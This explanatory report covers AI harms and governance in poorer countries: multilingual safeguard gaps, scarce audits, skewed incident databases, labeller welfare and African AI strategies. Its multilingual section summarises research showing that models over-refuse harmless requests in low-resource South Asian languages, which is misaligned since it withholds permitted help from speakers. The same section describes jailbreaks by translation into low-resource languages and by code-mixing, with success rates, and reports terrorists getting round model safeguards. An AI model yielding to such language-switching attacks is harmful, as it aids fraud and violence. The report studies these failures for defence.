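The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In *Why We Should All Be Worried About AI in Elections*, an article for the technology magazine Rest of World, Poggiali and Itodo (2026) complain that the 193 member states paid little attention to elections in two days of debate. They argue that this neglect could undermine progress on everything else the meeting discussed, including safety and human rights. Manipulated elections could well produce governments that care less about those issues, but one meeting's agenda is weak evidence for that prediction.

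The UN had given the subject some attention. Days before the meeting, its political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, launched UNDP's *From Promise to Practice* (2026), a publication on AI in electoral administration (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo calls for responsible use of AI*). But the publication is mainly about how electoral authorities can use AI themselves, for tasks such as reading ballots. It only partly answers Poggiali and Itodo, because counting ballots accurately does not help a commission deal with a cloned voice.

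### Why is there a gap?

Market size partly explains which countries Facebook prioritized. Brazil, India and the United States, all huge markets, were in its top tier. But Iran was in tier one even though American sanctions left Facebook little business there, so managers must have considered political risk as well as revenue. Money also limited moderation in general. In a 2019 note, a Facebook employee warned that the company was overspending its budget for human review and would have to cut capacity.

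Pressure from powerful governments is another likely cause. American and European politicians can summon a company's executives, fine the company or change the laws that govern it. OpenAI's renewed attention to manipulation suggests that European rules can put a risk back on a company's list. Meta's 2025 decision is evidence that political pressure matters separately from market size, because it followed a shift in American politics while the American market stayed about the same size. It also shows that pressure at home can reduce protection as well as increase it.

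Each additional language adds to the cost of moderation, since a new classifier needs examples and people who can label them. Van Damme found weak moderation in Namibia's local languages, all of which have far fewer speakers than English. But Hindi and Bengali each have hundreds of millions of speakers, and Facebook had about 340 million users in India by 2021. The company had the means to build Hindi and Bengali classifiers earlier. It later said it had invested significantly in both languages and reduced the amount of hate speech people saw.

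Companies may have good reason to be wary of helping governments police elections, as Bangladesh's orders to remove "fake" posts suggest. Van Damme concludes that Singapore's strict rules protected its election but risked restricting free expression. CIPESA's *Kenya's 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights* (2026) describes law as the main instrument of control over Kenya's media and reports that courts have been criticised for awarding large damages against bloggers.

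The danger of abuse is a reason to refuse some government requests, but it doesn't explain why Facebook had not translated its rules into all of Ethiopia's official languages. Deference to a government also sometimes leads to too little moderation. Facebook's researchers wrote that they had not proposed the RSS for designation under the company's rules because of "political sensitivities", a reference to the group's ties to India's government. Companies can avoid part of the problem by paying independent fact-checkers and giving them better detection tools, since neither step lets a minister decide what counts as false.

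## Do AI safeguards work less well in some languages?

Facebook had to build a separate classifier before its software could catch hate speech in Hindi. A chatbot can answer in Hindi as soon as it is released, because its training text included the language, but its developer's safeguards may work less well in Hindi. In most published tests, models give unsafe answers more often than they do in English when the language is low-resource, meaning that little digital text is available for training. The gap seems to have shrunk a great deal since 2023 for harmful requests that are simply translated, but it is still large for requests that mix two languages in one sentence. Models also make more ordinary mistakes in languages that made up little of their training text.

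### Why a safeguard trained on English can fail

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current AI models for only a small fraction of them, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. If that text includes little Twi, a Ghanaian language, the model is worse at working out what a Twi sentence means, including whether it is a request for something dangerous.

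Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are usually smaller than words. Software picks the most frequent pieces in the training text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in Amharic or Quechua may break into several fragments that mean little on their own. This makes the meaning harder to recover. It also makes the text more expensive to process, since companies usually charge by the token. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that using AI in other languages can cost up to five times as much as in English, and that the systems tend to be slower and less responsive to safeguards.

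After this first stage, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good and bad answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that this safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. The Forum is an industry body, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

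Developers therefore rely on refusals learned in English carrying over to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested this by measuring the signal inside models that accompanies a refusal. It reports that for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English in most combinations of model and language. The models seemed to represent the topic of a request without linking it to refusal. These results don't show how often safeguards fail, because a model with a weak signal may still refuse, or may give an answer too garbled to help anyone.

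*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small open models preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one, using 100 examples that the researchers translated into each language they tested. The preference was weaker in the lower-resource languages.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that translated safety training reduced harmful answers when the training was in a high-resource language, but did little or nothing when it was in a low-resource one. A likely reason is that safety examples can't make up for a model's limited ability in the language.

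Many companies also use filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Filters learn from examples too. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* argues that when companies extend a model to new languages, the safety work often comes later and relies on translated data, fewer human raters and less testing by people who try to break the safeguards. The Forum says it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both. Developers need to know the source to fix the right part.

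Companies can miss safeguard failures in languages that nobody tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 languages, and tests of whether a model will help with weapons or serious cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. Writing a biological weapons test in Hausa requires native fluency and expert knowledge of biology, and few people have both. Export-control law may also limit who can see the questions.

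The Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers. Languages that have many speakers or are used by dangerous groups would get full testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety. Facebook's ranking of countries for election protection is similar and has the same weakness, since a language with few speakers can still be the only one a patient or voter reads. But the Forum also wants tests of deliberate attacks to cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language. Fixing a weak safeguard in Swahili would therefore address the concerns of both critics who want attention to African users and funders who worry about catastrophe.

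### How much research looks beyond English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from the main language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. Papers that covered only English outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, which has more native speakers than any other language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. The review also looked at 20 multilingual models and found that the developers of only five reported any safety work in more than one language.

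The lead is growing partly because the field is growing, since a constant share of more papers produces a larger gap. The count also stops in 2024, before many of the tests described here. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August 2026, still found that English dominated every type of study.

### What the tests found

In early tests from 2023, harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. The terrorism advice that GPT-4 gave in Zulu dates from the same period. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found all of them less safe in languages other than English.

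More recent findings are mixed. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together several experiments that the three ran with colleagues. One tested open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families on 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models produced far more unsafe answers in the low-resource languages and in those with non-Latin scripts. Safety training in English alone often did not prevent these failures.

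*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports exact numbers for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave it the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages:

| Language | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 of 75 | 6.7% |
| Swahili | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
| All five languages other than English | 35 of 375 | 9.3% |

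The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the sample was small. A model that gave unsafe answers 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 75 tries, so the zero for English doesn't mean the model is perfectly safe in English. The statistical test also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 prompts in five languages.

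One program translated the prompts and another judged the answers. The researchers checked for translation errors and found that these could change a language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. They did not check how often the judging program was wrong.

Errors in judging answers could matter a good deal. In the Singapore-led joint test for which Kenya's institute labelled Kiswahili answers, the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's summary reports that safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get around a model's rules, especially outside English. It also reports that the AI models judging the answers often disagreed with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

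*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that models often write ungrammatical text in languages they are weak in. A judge may count a garbled answer as safe because it helps nobody, or as unsafe because the model did not refuse. Published rates of unsafe answers may therefore be too high or too low, and a small difference between two languages is weak evidence that safeguards work less well in one of them.

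The gap does not closely follow national wealth. Japanese was one of the languages in which models did worst in 2023. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that a later study found attacks worked much better in Polish than in English. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) introduced a safety dataset for Albanian, another European language with few resources. Many Nigerians and Kenyans use chatbots in English, and most Latin Americans can use Spanish or Portuguese. People who can use only a poorly covered language have the least protection. In many African countries, they are likely to be poorer and more rural than people who can switch to English or French.

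### Mixing languages in one sentence

Millions of people mix two languages in the same message, which researchers call code-mixing. For example, somebody in Delhi may start a message in Hindi, finish it in English and type all of it in Latin letters.

Code-mixing, or combining languages in one message, weakens safeguards more than a change of language does in most recent tests. Banerjee and colleagues describe an experiment in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% in mixed language. The rate passed 90% in some cases involving Arabic or Hindi. The weakness also appeared in mixed-language messages from real users, not only in prompts that researchers wrote.

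The experiment suggests a cause. Words such as "violence" strongly affect whether a model refuses a prompt written only in English, but in a prompt that mixes languages, the harmless words around them have more effect. A model could therefore have good safeguards in Hindi and in English and still fail when somebody combines the two, so adding Hindi to the safety training may not be enough.

The researchers built a correction that detects this shift and puts the weight back on the important words. They report that it recovers about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. Applied to the average figures, this would reduce the 69% to about 21%:

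69 − 0.8 × (69 − 9) = 21

That is a large improvement, though the rate is still more than twice as high as in English. Banerjee and colleagues are describing their own method, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

These figures apply only to harmful requests, which most people never make, so they don't mean that an ordinary user in Delhi gets a harmful answer 69% of the time. The direct danger is that somebody who wants help with a fraud or an attack is more likely to get it. The victims may well live nearby, since a fraudster who writes in Hindi and English probably wants to reach people who read those languages.

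### Mistakes without an attacker

A person who asks an innocent question can also be harmed by a wrong answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports several errors in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. They include the confusion of antibiotics with insecticides that Orembo cites, and machine translations that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". A patient who believes that a drip contains insecticide may refuse it, and a patient whose doctor reads "diabetes" instead of "gonorrhoea" may get the wrong drug.

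These are examples, and the panel does not estimate how often such errors reach patients or how many people they have hurt. Human interpreters also make mistakes, and many clinics have no Tigrinya interpreter, so a fair comparison would be with whatever the clinic would otherwise do.

AI can also help in languages that developers have neglected. The panel reports that community health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a clinical support tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Later studies in Kenya found that similar support improved outcomes, but those studies used English. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless somebody has adapted and tested it for that language and culture.

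Wiaterek and colleagues write that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, which can spread disinformation and reduce people's trust in the tools. For example, a chatbot could give the right voter registration deadline in English but the wrong one in Hausa.

Correcting an AI model's mistake in English may not correct it in other languages. Banerjee and colleagues tested methods that edit a single fact inside a model without retraining it, using five European languages and three Indian ones (Hindi, Tamil and Kannada). Edits made in English often failed to carry over to the Indian languages. These methods are still mainly research tools, so it is unclear how often this happens when companies update commercial chatbots.

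Some harmful answers are fluent and factually plausible but offensive or unfair to the people they describe. In another of the experiments, covering 11 cultures, small and medium-sized models passed standard checks for abusive language, yet local reviewers judged some of their answers harmful. In a Singaporean exercise, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. A filter built from English insults would probably miss many of these. Similarly, the UN panel says that a safeguard designed around other countries' scams may not recognise an East African scam that uses local languages and mobile money.

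### Refusing harmless requests

Safeguards can also be too strict. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts or treated politically sensitive subjects as unsafe, while others let unsafe answers through. A farmer who is refused an answer about pesticide doses loses information that an English speaker would have received. Refusing political questions can also leave voters less informed, and a test that counts only unsafe answers would record those refusals as successes.

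In the study, the safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts, but agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. Suppose the verdict in each language independently has an 84% chance of being the expected one. All 12 would then be as expected for about 12% of prompts (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). If the study required all 12 to match, its result is compatible with fairly reliable verdicts in each language, though a 16% error rate would still be too high for a safeguard.

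More refusals do not necessarily make a model safer, either. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes another test in 12 Indian languages by the same two researchers. One style of prompt made models refuse more often but did not stop the harmful answers. A developer who responds to bad test results by making a model more cautious in Bengali may therefore make it less useful to Bengali speakers without making it safer.

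### Is the gap closing?

The problem is probably shrinking for harmful requests that are simply translated. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found low rates of harmful answers to these requests and no statistically significant effect of language within any single model, although every model still did best in English. These rates and the 9.3% for Llama are far below the 79% from 2023. The tests used different models, prompts and scoring, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much safeguards have improved. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* finds its lower figure consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training.

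The evidence on models' general performance is less encouraging. The UN panel cites recent studies showing that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "are not narrowing". Both findings can be true because a model can refuse a request for a bomb recipe in Swahili by recognising a familiar kind of danger, but it must know Swahili well to translate a prescription correctly.

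Better language skills could make weak safeguards more dangerous. A model that writes poor Hausa gives poor help to a criminal who asks for it in Hausa. If its Hausa improves but its safety training does not, the criminal gets more useful help when the model fails to refuse. Developers need to improve the two together, but at present the safety work usually comes second.

All these tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, and many used small open models, so the leading companies' newest systems may do better. But results on small models are relevant to poorer countries, where researchers and local developers often have little computing power and use open models without modifying them.

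The UN panel's second brief, from November 2026, finds large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and safeguards that people can bypass more easily in some low-resource ones, according to the summary in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* by UNIN, a network of UN staff. A UN news story in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), extends the concern to Caribbean creoles. The panel's brief also encourages countries to consider open models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the brief's advice that countries can adapt these models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully selected local data, though investment in such data is scarce.

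Adapting an open model can weaken its safeguards further, as the panel's July report warns. If a health ministry trained such a model on Kinyarwanda medical records, the model might translate better but refuse harmful requests less reliably. The ministry would need to run its own tests in Kinyarwanda to find out.

Some of these weaknesses look fixable with small changes to a model. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that adjusts only the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) most responsible for harmful answers in each language, about 3% of the total. It improved safety in all ten languages they tested without reducing general ability. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that the same method reduced unsafe answers on a second set of prompts, including in Bengali, Telugu and Tamil. The panel estimates that more than 1,000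 languages already have the speakers, digital presence and data that developers would need to include them properly in AI systems, so a lack of text is no longer a good explanation for leaving those languages out.

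## Who checks the AI systems that poorer countries already use?

Governments in poorer countries already use AI to rank children for social workers, set health insurance premiums and match people with jobs. Outside experts have published checks on very few of these systems. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but they usually could not find out whether a government still used an algorithm or how well it worked.

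The most thorough count of such checks, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026), found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The paper comes from Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and also exists in a version titled *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*.

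### How Eticas counted

In the paper's strict sense, an audit is an independent examination of one specific system, in use or close to use, with documented findings. The count includes second-party audits, where a developer or funder gives an outside auditor access, and third-party audits by people with no such arrangement. It excludes journalism, advocacy, maps of government policy and ratings of how ready a country is for AI.

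The paper describes eight cases as audits. Five are from Latin America, and two of those remain unpublished. In another of the five, a court ordered experts to examine the face recognition system that Buenos Aires used to catch fugitives. They found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The other three cases are academic studies from India of commercial face or speech software. Eticas found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

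The total depends on how one counts groups of similar checks. GobLab, a lab at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen government models and published summaries. Eticas did thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency. If each system is counted separately, these two projects alone add up to at least 25 checks, so the total stays under twenty only if each project counts once or not at all. Even forty checks would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

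The comparison with rich countries is less certain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, but they don't count published audits in Britain or any other rich country. New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms for bias, but fewer than 5% of the employers concerned published an audit.

Eticas also has an interest in the paper's conclusion. It sells audits through a commercial arm, Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and the paper recommends that funders require independent evaluation. The paper discloses these ties, but much of its evidence is Eticas's account of its own work.

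### Robot Laura

Robot Laura is software that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. It uses five rounds of vital signs taken over 24 hours to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit it and says the company behind Laura took part voluntarily.

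IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the results in full. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital and excluded the seven that belonged to children. Laura had flagged 818 of the remaining patients. Of those, 398 died and 420 went home, so about half the alerts were false. Only 23 of the 421 patients who died had received no alert. That rate of false alerts is reasonable if an alert means that a nurse checks on the patient. The cut-off for an alert depends partly on how many patients the staff can attend to.

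The auditors also concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and the 2026 paper repeats this, but the numbers are too small to support it. Laura missed one of the 12 women in that age group who died, and one of the 20 men. Among patients aged 40 to 59, it missed 4 of 52 women and 2 of 60 men, a difference that could also be due to chance. The other evidence is that 39% of alerts for the younger women were correct, compared with 68% for the younger men. But that means a larger share of the women's alerts were false, so if anything Laura overestimated their risk.

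A larger sample could answer the question, since Laura had millions of visits on record. The audit tested for differences by sex and age only, so it can't show whether the software works equally well for Black and white Brazilians. The IDB published the tables, so anyone can check the auditors' reasoning as well as the software.

### The audit that nobody released

Eticas's other detailed case is a national child protection system in southern South America. Confidentiality rules prevent Eticas from naming the country. The system covers 3.9 million children and combines 280 variables from sources including school records, criminal records and the census. Each month it produces lists of children for local offices in pilot areas to prioritise.

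Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe four faults that recur in their work, and this system had all of them. One is a proxy target, where a model predicts something easier to measure than the harm people care about. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, because it could predict that best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, some because the agency never hears of them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases.

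Another fault is that the system scored children whom its developers had excluded from the training data, namely 16- and 17-year-olds and those with no information about their parents. Migrant children were probably missing from much of the data too, since many have no national identity number. The model rated citizens as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children.

Bias can also survive when developers remove a sensitive variable. The model had no information on whether a child was indigenous, yet indigenous children received higher scores. Other variables, such as parents' education and the income of the municipality, can carry some of the same information. The higher scores could still be accurate. If the agency separates indigenous children from their families more often, an accurate prediction will reflect that, and the injustice may lie in the agency's decisions. The paper does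 not give the actual separation rates, which would help to show whether the scores are wrong or reflect what the agency does.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Eticas doesn't know whether they adopted any of its recommendations and only assumes the system is still running. Outsiders can't check these findings the way they can check those about Laura.

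### When the predicted event is rare

The remaining fault is an accuracy claim that does not hold up given how rare the predicted event is. About 3 in every 1,000 children in the data were separated from their families. The model's headline figure was an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 0.94. This means that, given a randomly chosen child who was later separated and another who was not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time, which is different from 94% accuracy.

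The system suggests alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that cut-off it flagged 73% of the children who were separated. Caseworkers need to know what an alert means, so the table applies these figures to 100,000 children. The last column shows how the same model would perform if separation were much more common.

| | 3 in 1,000 separated | 50 in 1,000 separated |
|---|---|---|
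| Children separated | 300 | 5,000 |
| Separated children with an alert | 219 | 3,650 |
| Separated children without an alert | 81 | 1,350 |
| Other children with an alert | 4,781 | about 4,556 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4.4% | 44% |

In the real system, about 1 alert in 23 would be correct. The AUC is the same in both columns, which contradicts Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that the rarity of the event inflates it. Because the AUC doesn't change, it can't reveal the false alarms. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, since a model that never raised an alert would be correct for about 99.7% of the children, compared with about 95% for the model in the first column.

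Whether 1 in 23 is acceptable depends on how the list is used. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated, so the list might be a good way to decide which families to offer help, but it would be a poor basis for an investigation. A caseworker who assumes that children without an alert are safe would also overlook 81 of the 300 children.

### Kenya's insurance premiums

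Some of the most useful checks don't appear in Eticas's count because journalists did them. Kenya's Social Health Authority uses an algorithm to set health insurance premiums for people in informal work, who make up more than 80% of workers and mostly have no official record of income. The algorithm estimates a household's income from 43 variables, such as roof material and toilet type, and the authority charges 2.75% of the estimate.

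The newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested the system with the Guardian and Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative outlet. The authority ignored an information request until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to reply. It then disclosed the formula and the variables but not their weights, so the reporters rebuilt the model from the government survey the authority had used. The rebuilt model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated those of most of the richest. This type of model pulls estimates towards the middle. One elderly couple who sometimes skip meals would pay more than 2.5 times what they should, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet.

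The real system may differ from the reconstruction. The reporters did not compare it with other ways of setting premiums, and the voluntary scheme it replaced charged informal workers a flat fee regardless of income. Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* reports the authority's reply that it designed the model for fairness and sustainability. But errors in these premiums can be dangerous. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) quotes a woman who has seen critically ill people go without treatment because they could not pay the premiums the system set for them.

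The reporters examined a specific system in use and published their code and results, meeting most of Eticas's criteria for an audit. Sub-Saharan Africa therefore gets more scrutiny than a count of zero suggests.

### Is money the problem?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce mainly for lack of funding, because auditors will appear once somebody pays. Some evidence supports this. Their thirteen assessments with GIZ were small projects, and each found something to fix. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, one recommendation was to remove farmers' identities from the data before releasing it. In Chile, Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* describes how GobLab developed tools for measuring bias with money from the national research agency, after the IDB's formal role had ended. IDB Lab's *ThemisAI* gives a budget of $194,000 for an algorithmic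 auditing project with Quantil, a Colombian firm.

These sums are small compared with what governments spend on AI. Brazil's national plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5% is for oversight and governance. Half a percent would be about $21 million, enough for roughly a hundred projects the size of the Colombian one.

A lack of money does not explain the most troubling cases, however. An international funder prompted the audit of the child protection system, but the report stayed secret. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. Kenya's health authority hired the consultancy IDinsight to evaluate its model. Just before the 2024 launch, IDinsight warned that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", but the government went ahead. According to the document that Africa Uncensored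 quotes, IDinsight itself advised focusing in the short term on risk management rather than accuracy.

In all three cases someone was able and willing to do the work, but no one had a duty to open the system to inspection, publish the findings or act on them. A funder could impose some of those duties by making audits a condition of its money, so funding might help even where a lack of it was not the problem.

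Audits also require skill. When the reporters tested the changes that IDinsight proposed, the share of correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%. Okolo and Raji report that many universities in the Global Majority lack specialised AI teachers and advanced computing, and that many top researchers move abroad. Computing power is less of an obstacle to audits than to building models, since an ordinary laptop can run a model like Kenya's. The shortage of skilled people is more serious, and paid work in their home countries might persuade some researchers to stay.

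Governments also need the capacity to act on what an audit finds, and paying auditors would not provide it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves call weak institutions the hardest constraint they meet in the Global South. They give the example of a landslide warning, which is useless if nobody can get it to the village in time.

The people who run an AI system may check it carefully even without an independent audit. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2026), Dennison, Jain and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and specialists behind eight free services in seven countries. One service sends health messages to about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. The study found that staff with local and professional knowledge did more for safety than technical expertise alone. But the interviewees were describing their own projects, and two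 of the four researchers had helped build three of the services.

### What incident databases record

With so few audits, the main public record of AI harm is a handful of databases of incidents, taken mostly from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes one in which a supplier's software scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event by whether it caused harm, could plausibly cause it, or is irrelevant. An earlier description, OECD's *Event Registry data*, states that the daily articles are all in English.

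The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, which human editors then review. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its submissions. The database held 1,460 incidents at the time, and the OECD monitor held 9,218. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the news stories submitted to the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English.

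*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sorted a third database, AIAAIC, by country. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) calculated Africa's average share of incidents in the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database from February 2020 to July 2026.

| Database | Place | Share of incidents |
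|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | United States | 46.9% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | United Kingdom | 6.5% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | China | 5.9% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | India | 2.3% |
| OECD monitor, 2020–2026 | Africa | about 1.3% |
| AI Incident Database, 2020–2026 | Africa | about 4.2% |

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, over a sixth of the world's population. Lower use of AI explains some of the gap. Okolo and Raji give internet access as 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide, so roughly a tenth of the world's internet users are African. If incidents were proportional to internet use, Africa would account for about 10% of them, well above either figure. This is only a rough guide, because a government can use AI to score people who have never been online.

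Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Small differences at each filter compound. If 80% of harms pass each filter in one country and 50% do in another, about 26% of harms in the first country reach the database, compared with under 2% in the second.

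Their example of a harm unlikely to get through is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and eventually the lender replaces the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

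News coverage was geographically skewed long before AI. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with disaster registries and found too many stories about Europe and too few about Southeast Asia. The registries let those researchers measure the skew, but AI harm has no comparable registry, so nobody knows how many African incidents are missing.

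The databases are still useful as a minimum count, and for tracking one kind of harm in one place as long as their bias stays roughly constant. They are a poor basis for ranking countries or types of harm. Iradukunda notes that most of the African incidents in them involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to discover than harm inside an institution. For example, a fake video of a candidate is easier to notice than a wrongly calculated insurance premium, because the video is meant for the public and the premium is sent privately. The databases may therefore overstate how much of Africa's AI problem is election manipulation.

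Better monitoring would also help people who worry mainly about frontier models. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, a terrorist group active around Lake Chad, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and design weapons. The group had found ways around the models' safeguards, and terrorists elsewhere could use the same methods.

### The people who label the data

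Some of the harm from AI falls on workers who help to make it safer. People have to read and label violent and sexual text to train the filters that detect it. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya for this through a contractor called Sama. The workers, whose labels helped to protect ChatGPT's users everywhere, read descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and suicide, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

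The medical evidence is stronger for people who moderated Facebook posts for the same contractor. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were part of a lawsuit against Meta and the contractor, and people with severe symptoms are more likely to sue, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among all moderators. Many of the Facebook moderators had also watched graphic videos, whereas the OpenAI team worked mainly with text.

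Journalists and a lawsuit exposed these conditions. An auditor examining a model's training data would normally check whether the labels are correct and have no particular reason to ask about the pay or health of the people who wrote them.

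## What do governments in the Global South want from AI policy?

Governments in the Global South mostly want AI to raise growth, improve public services and reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Many of their plans mention local harms such as disinformation and biased software, but few governments devote much money or staff to preventing them. Like wealthy countries, most therefore give these harms a low priority, and some benefit from the lack of scrutiny.

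### What African governments emphasise

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. They read each text in full and coded it by hand because the texts were too few and too varied to sort by computer.

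The study rated every strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and its depth, meaning whether it set out how to implement, monitor and enforce its aims. It also separated "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance and biased software. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced AI that pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

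All thirteen countries' strategies scored high on development. Their scores for safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Leaders' public statements sometimes differed from their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan classed Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as "Development Champions", whose statements present AI as a source of growth and say little about risk. Morocco's statements were the most cautious and addressed the dangers of advanced AI most fully.

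When governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural risks are largely absent, but this is a little too strong by their own definition, because Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which are both about dependence and concentrated power. The fear that people will lose control of AI itself does seem to be missing.

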